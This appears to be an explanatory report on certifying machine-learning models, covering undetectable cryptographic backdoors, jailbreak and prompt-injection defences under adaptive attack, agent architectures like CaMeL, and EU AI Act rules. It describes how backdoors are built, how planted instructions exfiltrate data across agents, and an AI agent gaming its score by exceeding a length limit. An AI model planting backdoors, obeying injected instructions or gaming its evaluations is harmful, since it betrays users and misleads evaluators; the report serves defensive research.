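The theory also assumes that the customer's computer rounds each operation to the nearest number it can represent and keeps extremely small numbers instead of replacing them with zero. Murray found that TensorFlow, a common library for running networks, replaces them with zero in float32. He worked out how to enlarge the allowances to cover this, but hasn't checked that part by machine. The theory doesn't cover fused operations, which combine several steps before rounding, or specialised low-precision chips.

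So even a repaired certificate is valid only for certain implementations of the network. Jia and Rinard recommended specifying which implementations a sound verifier's results cover, and a security certificate would have to include this too. If the owner later moved the model to a faster chip, the robustness certificates might no longer hold, even with the same weights. Another option is to restrict weights and activations to a coarse grid of values, so that the computer can remove the numerical error completely by rounding each result back to the grid. However, there has been much less research on training and verifying such networks.

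### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A supplier can also hide a backdoor without using rounding errors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that buys a classifier for loan applications. The supplier keeps a secret key and sells rejected applicants a tiny change to their details that guarantees approval, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on past applications, but it will never happen to test an application with the right change.

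Their first construction works with any classifier and uses digital signatures. A digital signature is a number that anyone can check against a message but only the holder of a secret key can compute. The supplier adds a check to the classifier that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the backdoor sets the output.

Nobody without the key can find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original, and seeing other people's backdoored inputs doesn't help them find a new one. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as does nearly all cryptography. However, someone who reads the classifier's code may notice the signature check, so the backdoor is guaranteed to be undetectable only to black-box auditors.

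The second construction defeats even a white-box auditor who also has all the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network called random Fourier features, whose answer is

the sign of Σ wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)).

The developer draws the gᵢ and bᵢ at random and trains only the wᵢ. A hostile supplier draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, so that the dot product of each gᵢ with a secret vector k is almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign and therefore the network's answer. The supplier can still train the network by the agreed method on the agreed data, and has to tamper only with the random numbers.

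To spot the backdoor, an auditor would have to notice that the gᵢ line up with an unknown direction. This is the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which is at least as hard as certain problems of finding short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). A similar backdoor for ReLU networks with one hidden layer relies on how hard it is to find a sparse pattern hidden in noisy data.

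Nobody has proved these assumptions, and a proof would also show that P and NP are different, but they seem to have withstood scrutiny so far. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) says that researchers examined the lattice assumptions extensively while choosing standards for encryption that quantum computers can't break. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) still uses a closely related lattice problem as an example of a problem that is hard to learn.

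### What the theorem means for certificates

Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a "significant roadblock" to certifying robustness. Suppose a training method always produced networks without adversarial examples, and a supplier could undetectably backdoor one of these networks. Every input to the backdoored network would have an adversarial example, yet no efficient test could distinguish that network from an honestly trained one. An evaluator who passed the honestly trained network after any number of attacks would have to pass the backdoored one too.

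The theorem limits how much a sound robustness prover can certify, but the certificates it does issue are still true, and a buyer can trust them as much as before. A sound prover can't certify any input that a backdoor within the budget can change, so it certifies nothing on the backdoored network. If it is also efficient, it must certify practically nothing on the honest network either, because otherwise an auditor could use it to tell the two networks apart.

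This is quite a strong argument for proofs over tests, provided the proof covers the arithmetic the deployed model uses. The attacks on MIPVerify show that a certificate can be false when it doesn't.

The 2022 white-box result is also limited in scope. It applies to networks with a single hidden layer and random first-layer weights, which would be a poor choice for a modern image classifier. Bogdanov and colleagues report that, in the version based on lattices, anyone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as good as the supplier's. That backdoor therefore gives the supplier no real advantage over an ordinary attacker, even if it is impossible to detect.

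Their own backdoor does give the supplier an advantage, and it works in deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input into fewer numbers, and the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink changes too much. The supplier knows a vector that can be added to any input with hardly any effect on the output. Under the lattice assumptions, no one else can feasibly find two inputs whose outputs match nearly as closely. An attacker might use the vector to make a harmful file look like a harmless one to a detector.

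If n is much larger than m, even an auditor with unlimited computing power could do only slightly better than guessing at telling the backdoored network from one without a backdoor. A robustness certificate offers no protection either, because the backdoor produces invariance-based adversarial examples, on which the output stays the same when it should change.

Other researchers are trying to extend the 2022 result to networks that people use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) plants a hidden sparse pattern in trained multi-layer image classifiers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) argues that every trained network already contains internal directions that an attacker can use as a backdoor, so the attacker would only have to find one. This second method is only conjectured to be undetectable, and a large gap remains between the proofs and modern networks.

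### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it, but training the network a little more won't always work. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that a supplier can rewrite any network as one of similar size that gives the same answers and that gradient-based training doesn't change at all.

The buyer could instead require a cryptographic proof that the supplier ran the agreed training program correctly. For the random-features backdoor, this helps only if the buyer also supplies the random numbers or has some guarantee that they were random. Producing the proof takes the supplier considerably more work than the training. The buyer must also know which training program to ask for, and many buyers pay a supplier because they don't.

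Randomized smoothing is easier and stops any backdoor whose changes are much smaller than the noise. But a supplier who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

A supplier with a particular target can defeat smoothing more directly. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax office that buys a model to flag suspicious returns. The supplier wants certain people never to be flagged, so it makes the model give the wrong answer throughout the region around their returns. Every noisy copy of those returns then gets the same wrong answer, and smoothing would even certify that answer with a large radius.

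Their alternative is to query the model on unrelated inputs and calculate the answer from its outputs. Their example is a program that adds numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and queries the program for x + u, then y − u, then the sum of the two results. With n = 100, x = 7, y = 5 and u = 38, the program should return 45, 67 and 12. At least one of the three results is wrong at most 45% of the time. The user repeats the procedure with new values of u and takes the most common answer, which is almost certainly right. Corrupting the program's answer to 7 + 5 wouldn't matter, because the user almost never queries that sum.

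The same approach can remove even undetectable backdoors from a model, without the buyer seeing the weights. It assumes only one thing about the model, that it is accurate on average, which the buyer can test. But it makes a strong assumption about the task: the correct answers must be close to a linear function or a polynomial, or belong to a class that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody knows a comparable rule that would give the label of one photograph from the labels of unrelated photographs. The authors describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work for real systems.

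### Honest and hostile suppliers

The evidence on rounding is reassuring if the supplier is honest. An ordinary float32 network has tiny rounding errors, and Murray's failed search suggests that false certificates are rare at useful budgets. Someone who chooses the input precisely may still find a false certificate close to the limit, as Jia and Rinard did. An evaluator could reasonably accept a proof that assumes exact arithmetic if the certified inputs pass with some margin.

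An honest supplier can still deliver a backdoored model if somebody else has tampered with the training data. Kaneko considers attackers who can control only the labels of some training examples, and proves that they can't use cryptography to hide their trigger rule. If training can teach the model the rule from labelled examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. In tests on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker and had a trigger rule the defender couldn't learn.

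The result is useful mainly after an incident, because the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. It doesn't help an evaluator who has no such examples and wants to know whether the model has a backdoor. It also doesn't apply if the supplier sets the weights directly or chooses the random numbers used in training.

If the supplier is hostile, the evaluator can't rely on accuracy tests, failed attacks or a reading of the weights. A proof is still useful if it accounts for rounding and specifies the arithmetic it covers. The evaluator would have to run the prover, and the customer would have to run the model only in an environment that the proof covers. Even then, a backdoor could work on uncertified inputs or with changes larger than the certified radius.

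Evaluators often can't tell which kind of supplier they have. A company may also, in good faith, sell a model built on weights it downloaded from somebody else. It would be safest to require every supplier to provide proofs that allow for rounding. This would lower an honest developer's certified accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point on MNIST, but by more than eight points on CIFAR-10, even with the measurements.

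## Can language models be certified against attack?

No current method can certify that a chatbot resists attack in general. The strongest guarantees apply to agents (language models that use tools such as email) and come from the software around the model.

The two kinds of attack that matter most are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material that the model processes for someone else.

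### Why perturbation budgets fit text badly

An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly, but can't change text slightly in the same way, because language models read tokens (words or pieces of words), and a token can only be replaced with a different token. *The Attacker Moves Second* notes that small changes in wording can change a model's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways. Gradients are therefore much less reliable for guiding attacks on text than on images.

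*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) argues that someone jailbreaking a chatbot has no reason to keep the change to the prompt small, because people don't have to miss it. The added text can be longer than the request.

An attacker can also abandon the original wording. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) includes a blunt harmful request and a rewrite that asks for much the same thing with almost none of the same wording. A budget large enough to cover such rewrites would also cover a huge number of harmless requests.

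"Harmful" has no formal definition either. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) use an "oracle" to decide what is harmful, which can be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. Any guarantee then depends on the oracle's labels. If the oracle is a classifier, it may have adversarial examples too.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

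*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. It used adaptive attacks based on gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search, and human attackers, including more than 500 in an online competition. The originally reported attack success rates against most of the defences were near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

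| Defence | How it works | Success rate of an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks which text the model should trust | over 95% |
| Circuit Breakers | trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model to ignore planted instructions | 96% |
| PIGuard | screens inputs with a separate classifier | 71% |
| MELON | runs the task twice and compares the model's actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

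Fixed attacks had succeeded against Spotlighting as little as 1% of the time, and against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time. The researchers chose the attack that seemed most promising for each defence and used different benchmarks, so the table can't be used to rank the defences.

The same pattern had appeared in image defences years earlier, but against those defences a simple program usually beats a human attacker. On a selected set of language-model scenarios, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The comparison is uneven because there were hundreds of participants and only one program, but a laboratory that ran only the program would have missed nearly a third of the successful attacks in that set.

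He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, found a smaller gap between static and adaptive attacks. They took the highest success rate against each defence and averaged these across defences. On one small model, the average rose from 21.7% under static attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones. On a second model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

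These figures probably overstate the effect of adapting, because He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases but, to save computation, ran the adaptive ones on only 40, which they drew from cases where the model was vulnerable.

Their own defence trains the model to check whether each action follows from the user's task, instead of looking for suspicious text. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded less than 10% of the time against it, with averages of 2.92% and 3.75% for the two models. Those averages match 7 and 9 successes in 240 attempts. The result is promising, but the defence's developers ran the tests, and many earlier defences also looked good when their own developers tested them.

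Shah and colleagues' defence kept part of its benefit under adaptive attack. They train a model so that its internal activity just before it answers is the same for a plain prompt and a manipulated version of it. They compared this with training the model to give the same output for both prompts. On GPT-OSS-20B, one set of static prompt injections succeeded 4.4% of the time against training on outputs and 29.6% against training on internal activity. The order reversed when an attacker was trained against each defended model, with success rates of 57.4% for training on outputs and 37.0% for training on internal activity. An evaluator who used only the static test would therefore have chosen the defence that was weaker against the adaptive attacker.

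Even with the better method, more than a third of those attacks succeeded, and neither method was effective against adaptive prompt injection on a second model, Gemma-4-E4B-it. Training on internal activity reduced the success rate of adaptive jailbreak attacks from nearly 100% to nearly zero on three of five models.

### Attack algorithms devised by AI agents

Adaptive attacks used to require scarce experts. In *Claudini*, AI agents started with code for more than 30 existing attack algorithms, then proposed a new one, programmed it, tested it and used the result to improve the next version.

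One target was a model that screens requests for a chatbot. The best existing algorithm got 48% of 40 harmful requests past it, and the agents' best algorithm got 80% past. The agents also developed algorithms on three unrelated models, using a task that did not involve prompt injection. The researchers then ran these algorithms against the largest version of MetaSecAlign. The best succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best existing algorithm after automatic tuning.

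The agents mostly recombined and tuned known ideas, and did much worse without the library of earlier attacks. One began to game its score after it ran out of improvements, for example by lengthening the added text beyond the limit, and those gains didn't carry over to new test cases. The algorithms also need access to the target's weights, so an outsider can't run them directly against a model whose weights are private. Newer agents are much more capable and would probably find stronger attacks.

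MetaSecAlign's record suggests that a certificate based on tests can become outdated within three months. When its developers published it in July 2025, they reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on one benchmark. By October, an adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time on the same benchmark, against the same defence. If agents can produce a better attack in a hundred automated experiments, such a certificate may become outdated even sooner, and nobody can know in advance when.

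Evaluators can use the same tools. They can also attack a model before its release, and a developer can give them the weights that outsiders lack. Each attack on the screening model took about 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, which one data-centre processor can do within an hour. *Claudini* proposes attacks by agents as the minimum test for any new defence, which seems a reasonable requirement for certification too.

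### Erasing what the attacker added

Kumar and colleagues' erase-and-check method gives a guarantee that holds for any attack of a stated size. It uses a filter that labels requests as harmful or safe. To protect against text added at the end of a request, the filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter labels any version harmful, the method rejects the prompt.

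Suppose the filter detects a harmful request, and an attacker adds 15 tokens that make the filter classify the result as safe. With d = 20, the program will at some point erase exactly those 15 tokens, whatever they are, and check the original request, which the filter detects. The share of harmful requests that the program detects under attack is therefore at least the share that the filter detects without an attack.

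A filter based on the language model Llama 2 caught 92% of 520 harmful requests. A smaller classifier trained for the task caught all 120 harmful requests in its test set. Both figures are certified detection rates, measured without running any attacks. With d = 20, the Llama 2 version accepted 97% of safe requests and the classifier version accepted 98%.

The amount of computation depends on where the attacker may add text. For a prompt of 50 tokens, including the attacker's, the program has to check:

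| Where the attacker may add tokens | Most tokens added | Versions to check |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 | 811 |
| Separately, anywhere | 6 | over 18 million |

In Kumar and colleagues' tests of the last case, the smaller filter averaged 0.32 seconds per prompt for up to two added tokens and 28 seconds for up to six.

The proof assumes that the harmful request keeps its original wording, so it doesn't cover a request that the attacker has rewritten. It also doesn't cover false alarms, so a certificate would need a separate limit on how many safe requests the program rejects. Kumar and colleagues don't certify that safe requests stay classified as safe, because users have no reason to get their own requests rejected. But an outsider who can plant text in a document might try to make an assistant refuse to process it.

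### Smoothing text

Randomized smoothing also works for text if random changes to words or characters take the place of Gaussian noise. One such defence, SmoothLLM, makes N altered copies of a prompt, runs the model on each and follows the majority. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the formal version of its guarantee. If each altered copy has a probability a of not jailbreaking the model, the defence holds with probability

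Pr(Bin(N, a) ≥ N/2).

With ten copies, this is about 95% when a = 0.7 but only 37% when a = 0.4, so voting helps only if the random changes usually spoil the attack.

To calculate a, the proof assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters of the added text have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds in practice, because an attack's success rate declines gradually as more characters change. It instead assumes that the attack then fails with probability at least 1 − ε, and uses measurements of two known attacks. This weaker assumption is more realistic, but both guarantees still depend on an assumption about the attack, so neither covers an attacker who finds text that still works after the random changes.

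*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* proves bounds that hold for any method of attack on smoothed detectors of harmful requests. For a detector based on GPT-4o, the certificates covered an average of 2.02 replaced tokens anywhere in the request. When the attacker could change only a region at the end, the average for a detector based on Llama-3-8B was 6.41 tokens. Each certificate requires running the detector on many randomly altered copies of the request.

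Two tokens is very little, since a common test attack adds 20. Under a strong white-box attack of that length, the model refused at most 2% of harmful requests with each of four defences that don't use randomness, and 62% to 88% with three randomised ones, including SmoothLLM. The researchers think 62% to 88% is much too optimistic because randomness hinders the attack's search, as it did for image defences. The true robustness of the randomised defences could be anywhere between what the small certificates guarantee and these scores.

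In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) randomly remove parts of the user's text, keep the fixed instructions around it, and train the model to cope with the gaps. Their proof covers only attacks that change a limited number of tokens. In tests, the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the system kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for methods that alter characters. The 1.2% is a measured rate rather than a guaranteed limit, and other attacks may succeed more often.

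### Bounds on edit distance

Certificates that count only replaced tokens don't cover attacks that insert or delete tokens. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. *RS-Del* (2023) certifies classifiers for this distance by making many copies of a text, deleting each token with probability p, then classifying the shortened copies and taking a vote.

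An attacker who replaces r tokens gains nothing from copies in which all r are missing, because the original text could have produced the same copies. This happens with probability pʳ. If a share μ of the original's copies get the winning label, at least μ − (1 − pʳ) of the altered text's copies must get it too. The certified radius is therefore

log(1 + ν − μ) / log p, rounded down,

where ν is the share that the label needs to win. With μ = 0.99, ν = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 6 edits. Raising p to 0.97 increases it to 22, if the classifier still gets 99% of the copies right.

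Deleting so many words makes short requests hard to classify. At p = 0.9 the classifier receives two words of a 20-word request on average, and at p = 0.97 it usually receives one or none. The method suits long documents, where a small sample of the words may be enough to identify the topic. As with other forms of smoothing, each certificate has a small chance of being false. *CERT-ED* (2024) proves a similar guarantee for text classifiers and shows that replacements are the worst case for its bound.

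Edit distance is a poor measure of meaning. Inserting "not" is a single edit that can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a paraphrase can preserve the meaning while changing nearly every word. A certificate for six edits could therefore require the same label for two texts that should be labeled differently, and also fail to cover most rewrites of a harmful request.

### Statistical bounds on harmful answers

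Statistical guarantees don't need a distance between texts. The simplest kind concerns one fixed prompt. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. If the oracle finds nothing harmful in n independent answers, the Clopper–Pearson method that Nazeri and colleagues use puts the chance of a harmful answer below

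1 − (α/2)^(1/n),

where α is the accepted chance of error. With 1,000 answers and α = 0.01, the limit is about 0.53%. If a million people sent that prompt, up to 5,300 harmful answers would still be consistent with the test. The limit also applies only to the settings used. In one example, Nazeri and colleagues found no harmful answers at a low level of randomness and four at a higher one.

Their main contribution is a lower limit on the chance that a model gives a harmful answer. The program steers its search towards harmful answers and adds up the exact probabilities that the model gives to each one it finds. If the oracle is right, the true chance of harm is at least that sum. This method can find dangers that are too rare to show up in ordinary sampling, but it can't certify that a model is safe, because that requires an upper limit.

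*BEAVER* (2025) extends the idea to a distribution of prompts, meaning a stated source from which the evaluator draws prompts at random. Its program labels each prompt as risky or not for a given model, and the evaluator calculates an interval for the share of risky prompts in the whole distribution. With 300 prompts per task, as in its experiments, an interval based on no risky labels would have an upper limit of about 1.2% at 95% confidence. But the program may miss some risky prompts, so the upper limit applies only to the share it would label as risky, and only the lower end of the interval is a guaranteed bound on the true share.

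*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) gives an upper limit on the share of attacks that a guardrail misses. The guardrail is a language model instructed to screen inputs, and the method tries several versions of its instructions. One version might do well by luck, so the proof divides the accepted chance of error by the number of versions. If a version misses none of 500 attacks, the upper limit on its miss rate at 95% confidence is 0.6% if it was the only version tried and 1.2% if it was one of 20. This correction would be sensible in any certification test.

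Like the statistical bounds for image classifiers, this bound assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the test sample. It is useful for estimating how often ordinary users will run into problems, but it offers little protection against a determined attacker, who has no reason to choose inputs from that source.

### Limiting what untrusted text can trigger

Developers of agents can assume that an attacker will fool the model, and can use ordinary code to limit the damage. The best-known design, CaMeL, divides the work between two language models (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026).

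Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some meeting notes and email the summary to a colleague. The first model receives the request but never the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, passes them to the second model for a summary and emails the result to the colleague. The second model reads the notes but can't use any tools. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call, it can also check a security policy, such as a rule that private data may go only to people with permission to read it.

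If the notes contain a planted instruction to email them to a stranger, the second model may obey it and write a misleading summary. But the program contains no step that sends anything to a stranger, and nothing in the notes can add one. This property, called control-flow integrity, doesn't depend on the wording of the attack or on how well either model resists it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks.

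*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that works in a similar way but plans one step at a time. FIDES labels all data by how confidential and how trustworthy it is, and hides untrusted data from the planning model where possible. It stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it had suitable policies, but practical attacks got through without them, so a certificate for FIDES would have to name the policies as well as the software.

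### The cost in usefulness

These designs make agents less useful because the plan has to anticipate what the data will contain. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks that required several agents. The share of completed tasks fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Many failures occurred when the need for an extra step became apparent only after an agent had seen a result. Stronger models are probably better at planning for such cases, so the loss may continue to shrink.

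Costa and colleagues measured a smaller loss of usefulness for FIDES. With the policies switched off, its extra machinery reduced usefulness by 6.3% compared with a basic agent. With the policies enforced, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used the reasoning model o1. Hiding untrusted data lets the agent take actions that the policy would otherwise block.

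Protection reduces performance much more for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write the whole plan before it saw the screen, with alternatives for anything that might appear. The plans averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without this protection.

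### What the system guarantees leave out

Control-flow integrity fixes the possible steps but not the data that passes through them. An attacker can still falsify a summary or influence which of the planned branches the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call the second problem branch steering. In their example, an agent that expects to close a cookie notice clicks on an advertisement made to look like one and lands on a malicious website. The researchers tried checking the screen against the page's underlying code and asking a second model, but found attacks that could defeat each check.

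*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) instead proposes giving each branch a list of permitted websites and tools before the agent starts. Nothing the agent reads later can extend the list. If the plan needs a security-critical value that no approved source can supply, the agent asks the user. This restores a firm limit on the damage, but it interrupts the user more often and works only if the list is right.

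In some tasks, instructions can't be separated from data. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. The agent has to read the list to find out what to do, so anyone who can add an item can influence its actions. A policy can forbid dangerous actions, but it can't separate the items the user would have wanted from the rest.

A guarantee for each agent also doesn't extend to a system of several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applications. A planted instruction passed through the first two agents as untrusted data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

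Their repair passes instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the repair, in 949 attempts per model. The repair lowered the completion rate on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 percentage points on average. The lack of successful attacks is weak evidence of security by itself, because attacks also never succeeded against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL, and the researchers warn that stronger adaptive attacks might succeed. The argument that untrusted text can't reach the planning model is much stronger evidence.

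That argument assumes the interpreter works correctly, but Peters-Gill and colleagues report a known flaw. If untrusted data decides whether the program changes a value, the interpreter may still treat that value as trusted. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL's plans use a subset of Python, whose flexible rules make it hard to check the flow of data before a program runs, and recommends a stricter language. These are ordinary software problems, and evaluators could examine the interpreter by the usual methods or ask for a formal proof.

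None of these designs prevents jailbreaks. They treat the user's request as trusted, so if the user is the attacker, the interpreter will carry out a harmful plan unless a policy forbids one of its steps.

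## What do certification schemes and laws require, and how do they handle new attacks?

The European Union's AI Act requires some AI systems to resist adversarial examples, but it sets no perturbation budget, test method or pass mark. The EU also has no certification scheme for machine-learning models, although its cybersecurity certificates involve graded attack tests.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

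The AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include AI that decides university admissions or judges creditworthiness, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, developers must take technical measures against adversarial examples, poisoned training data and several other kinds of attack. The European Commission's *Article 15*, an online guide to the provision, adds that the measures should suit the system's risks and context.

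Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act uses some of these words differently from researchers. In the Act, "robustness" means resistance to unintentional errors and faults, while resistance to adversarial examples comes under "cybersecurity". A supplier who had tested a model only on blurred and noisy pictures might truthfully say that it met the Act's robustness requirement, but a buyer who knew the research literature would probably take this to mean that the model had been tested against attacks.

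The Act is also vague about how resilient systems must be. They must be "as resilient as possible" to accidental faults, but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues think this sets a slightly lower standard for attacks, because developers have less control over attackers than over their own mistakes. They add that nobody can foresee every attack or guarantee complete protection against a known one, and that the Act accepts some remaining risk.

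Developers must consider the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. These can conflict, and Article 15 doesn't resolve the conflict. For example, the leading public network for CIFAR-10 is 73.71% accurate under attack. A developer with a similar score could argue that nobody does better, and an authority could reply that a security gate shouldn't be wrong a quarter of the time under attack.

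It does require the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may look more robust under one metric than another. Researchers often measure how much a model's accuracy drops under attack and treat a smaller drop as better. By that measure, Melis and colleagues' second network, which lost 17 points under AutoAttack, was more robust than their first, which lost about 32, even though the first still classified more of the attacked images correctly. A developer who could choose the metric after the test could therefore pick the one that favored its preferred model.

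The Act also applies to whole systems, whereas most research on robustness concerns models. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as requiring developers to assess each component and then combine the results. They suggest deciding whether a weakness is specific to AI by imagining the model replaced by rules that a person wrote, and checking whether the weakness would remain. At a face-recognition gate, a stolen database password would still work after the replacement, but a mask designed to fool the network would not, so only the weakness to the mask is specific to AI.

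For most uses on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk areas, such as education and employment, the developer assesses its own system. Outside bodies have a role only for the biometric systems on that list, such as those that identify people at a distance, and for some regulated products. A credit-scoring model could therefore pass its assessment under Article 15 without anyone outside the company attacking it. The developer must state in the system's instructions the level of robustness and cybersecurity it tested, but the Act doesn't specify which attacks to test.

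### Late standards and later dates

Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The Commission asked two European standards organisations to write them by 30 April 2025, and its request covered robustness and cybersecurity. Once the Commission approves a standard, it becomes "harmonised", and authorities presume that anyone who follows it complies with the corresponding part of the Act. Companies may comply in other ways, but they then have to show that they meet the requirements.

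In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council cited the late standards and missing national authorities as reasons to postpone the high-risk rules, including Article 15.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as education and employment (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

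As of December 2026, Article 15 does not yet bind anybody. If a company has sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant new date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

Suppose a company starts selling an AI system for screening job applicants in November 2027. Two years later, somebody publishes an attack that lets people change the system's answers at will. Article 15 doesn't require the company to do anything about the attack. If the company retrains the model to resist it, and that counts as a significant change in design, all the high-risk rules start to apply. The exemption could therefore discourage the company from fixing the model. Other laws may still require a fix. The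 EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from 11 December 2027, obliges makers of software and hardware to handle vulnerabilities throughout a product's life.

Nolte and colleagues warn that standards could also become outdated quickly. A standard that named particular attacks would give laboratories specific tests to run, but developers would soon learn to pass them. The RobustBench leaderboard has already had this problem with AutoAttack, and it can add a better attack much faster than a standards committee can.

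### General-purpose models

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most powerful language models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must give these models an "adequate" level of cybersecurity protection, and carry out and document adversarial testing. Nolte and colleagues note that the Act's explanation of this duty mentions circumventing safety measures, which would include jailbreaks. They found no corresponding duty to withstand accidental problems, such as noisy data.

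It is unclear whether "adequate" means less than the "appropriate" level required of high-risk systems, and neither word gives evaluators a figure to test against. In English, "adequate" could mean a bare minimum, but several other language versions, including the French and German, use the same word in both places, so the difference may come from the translation.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 under *Article 113* of the original Act, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) confirms that the July regulation didn't postpone them. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce them. It can demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

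A duty to test is much weaker than a duty to pass. A provider that attacks its own model, succeeds every time and records the results has met the testing requirement, though it must still deal with the risks it found. Given how the twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* performed, a duty to test may be the most that a law could reasonably demand at present. With a pass mark of, say, a 5% attack success rate, most of those defences would have passed on their developers' own figures, but most would have failed a few months later.

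The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) aims to improve the supply of evaluators, because most leading organisations that test models before release are outside the Union. The Commission plans to propose criteria for external evaluators and to support a European evaluation capacity in 2027, which must cover cybersecurity. This capacity will examine what models can do and how well providers' safeguards work, but it "will not be a conformity assessment body", so it won't issue certificates. The plan also includes a separate platform for testing how well AI performs defensive tasks such as finding flaws in software. That platform won't check compliance with the AI Act either. The plan refers readers to the AI Act for adversarial attacks and prompt injection against AI products themselves.

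### European cybersecurity certificates

The EUCC is the European Union's version of Common Criteria. ENISA's *EUCC Certification Scheme* describes it as voluntary, with two assurance levels. The Commission amended the scheme on 8 December 2025, changing the rules on product series and on keeping certificates up to date. The amendment also updated the method for scoring attacks on smart cards.

The EUCC's supporting documents cover integrated circuits, smart cards, hardware security boxes and products as specific as the motion sensors in lorry tachographs, but none of the documents that ENISA lists concerns AI. A laboratory evaluating an AI product under the EUCC could examine the ordinary software in the usual way, but it would have to invent the requirements and the scale of effort for the model.

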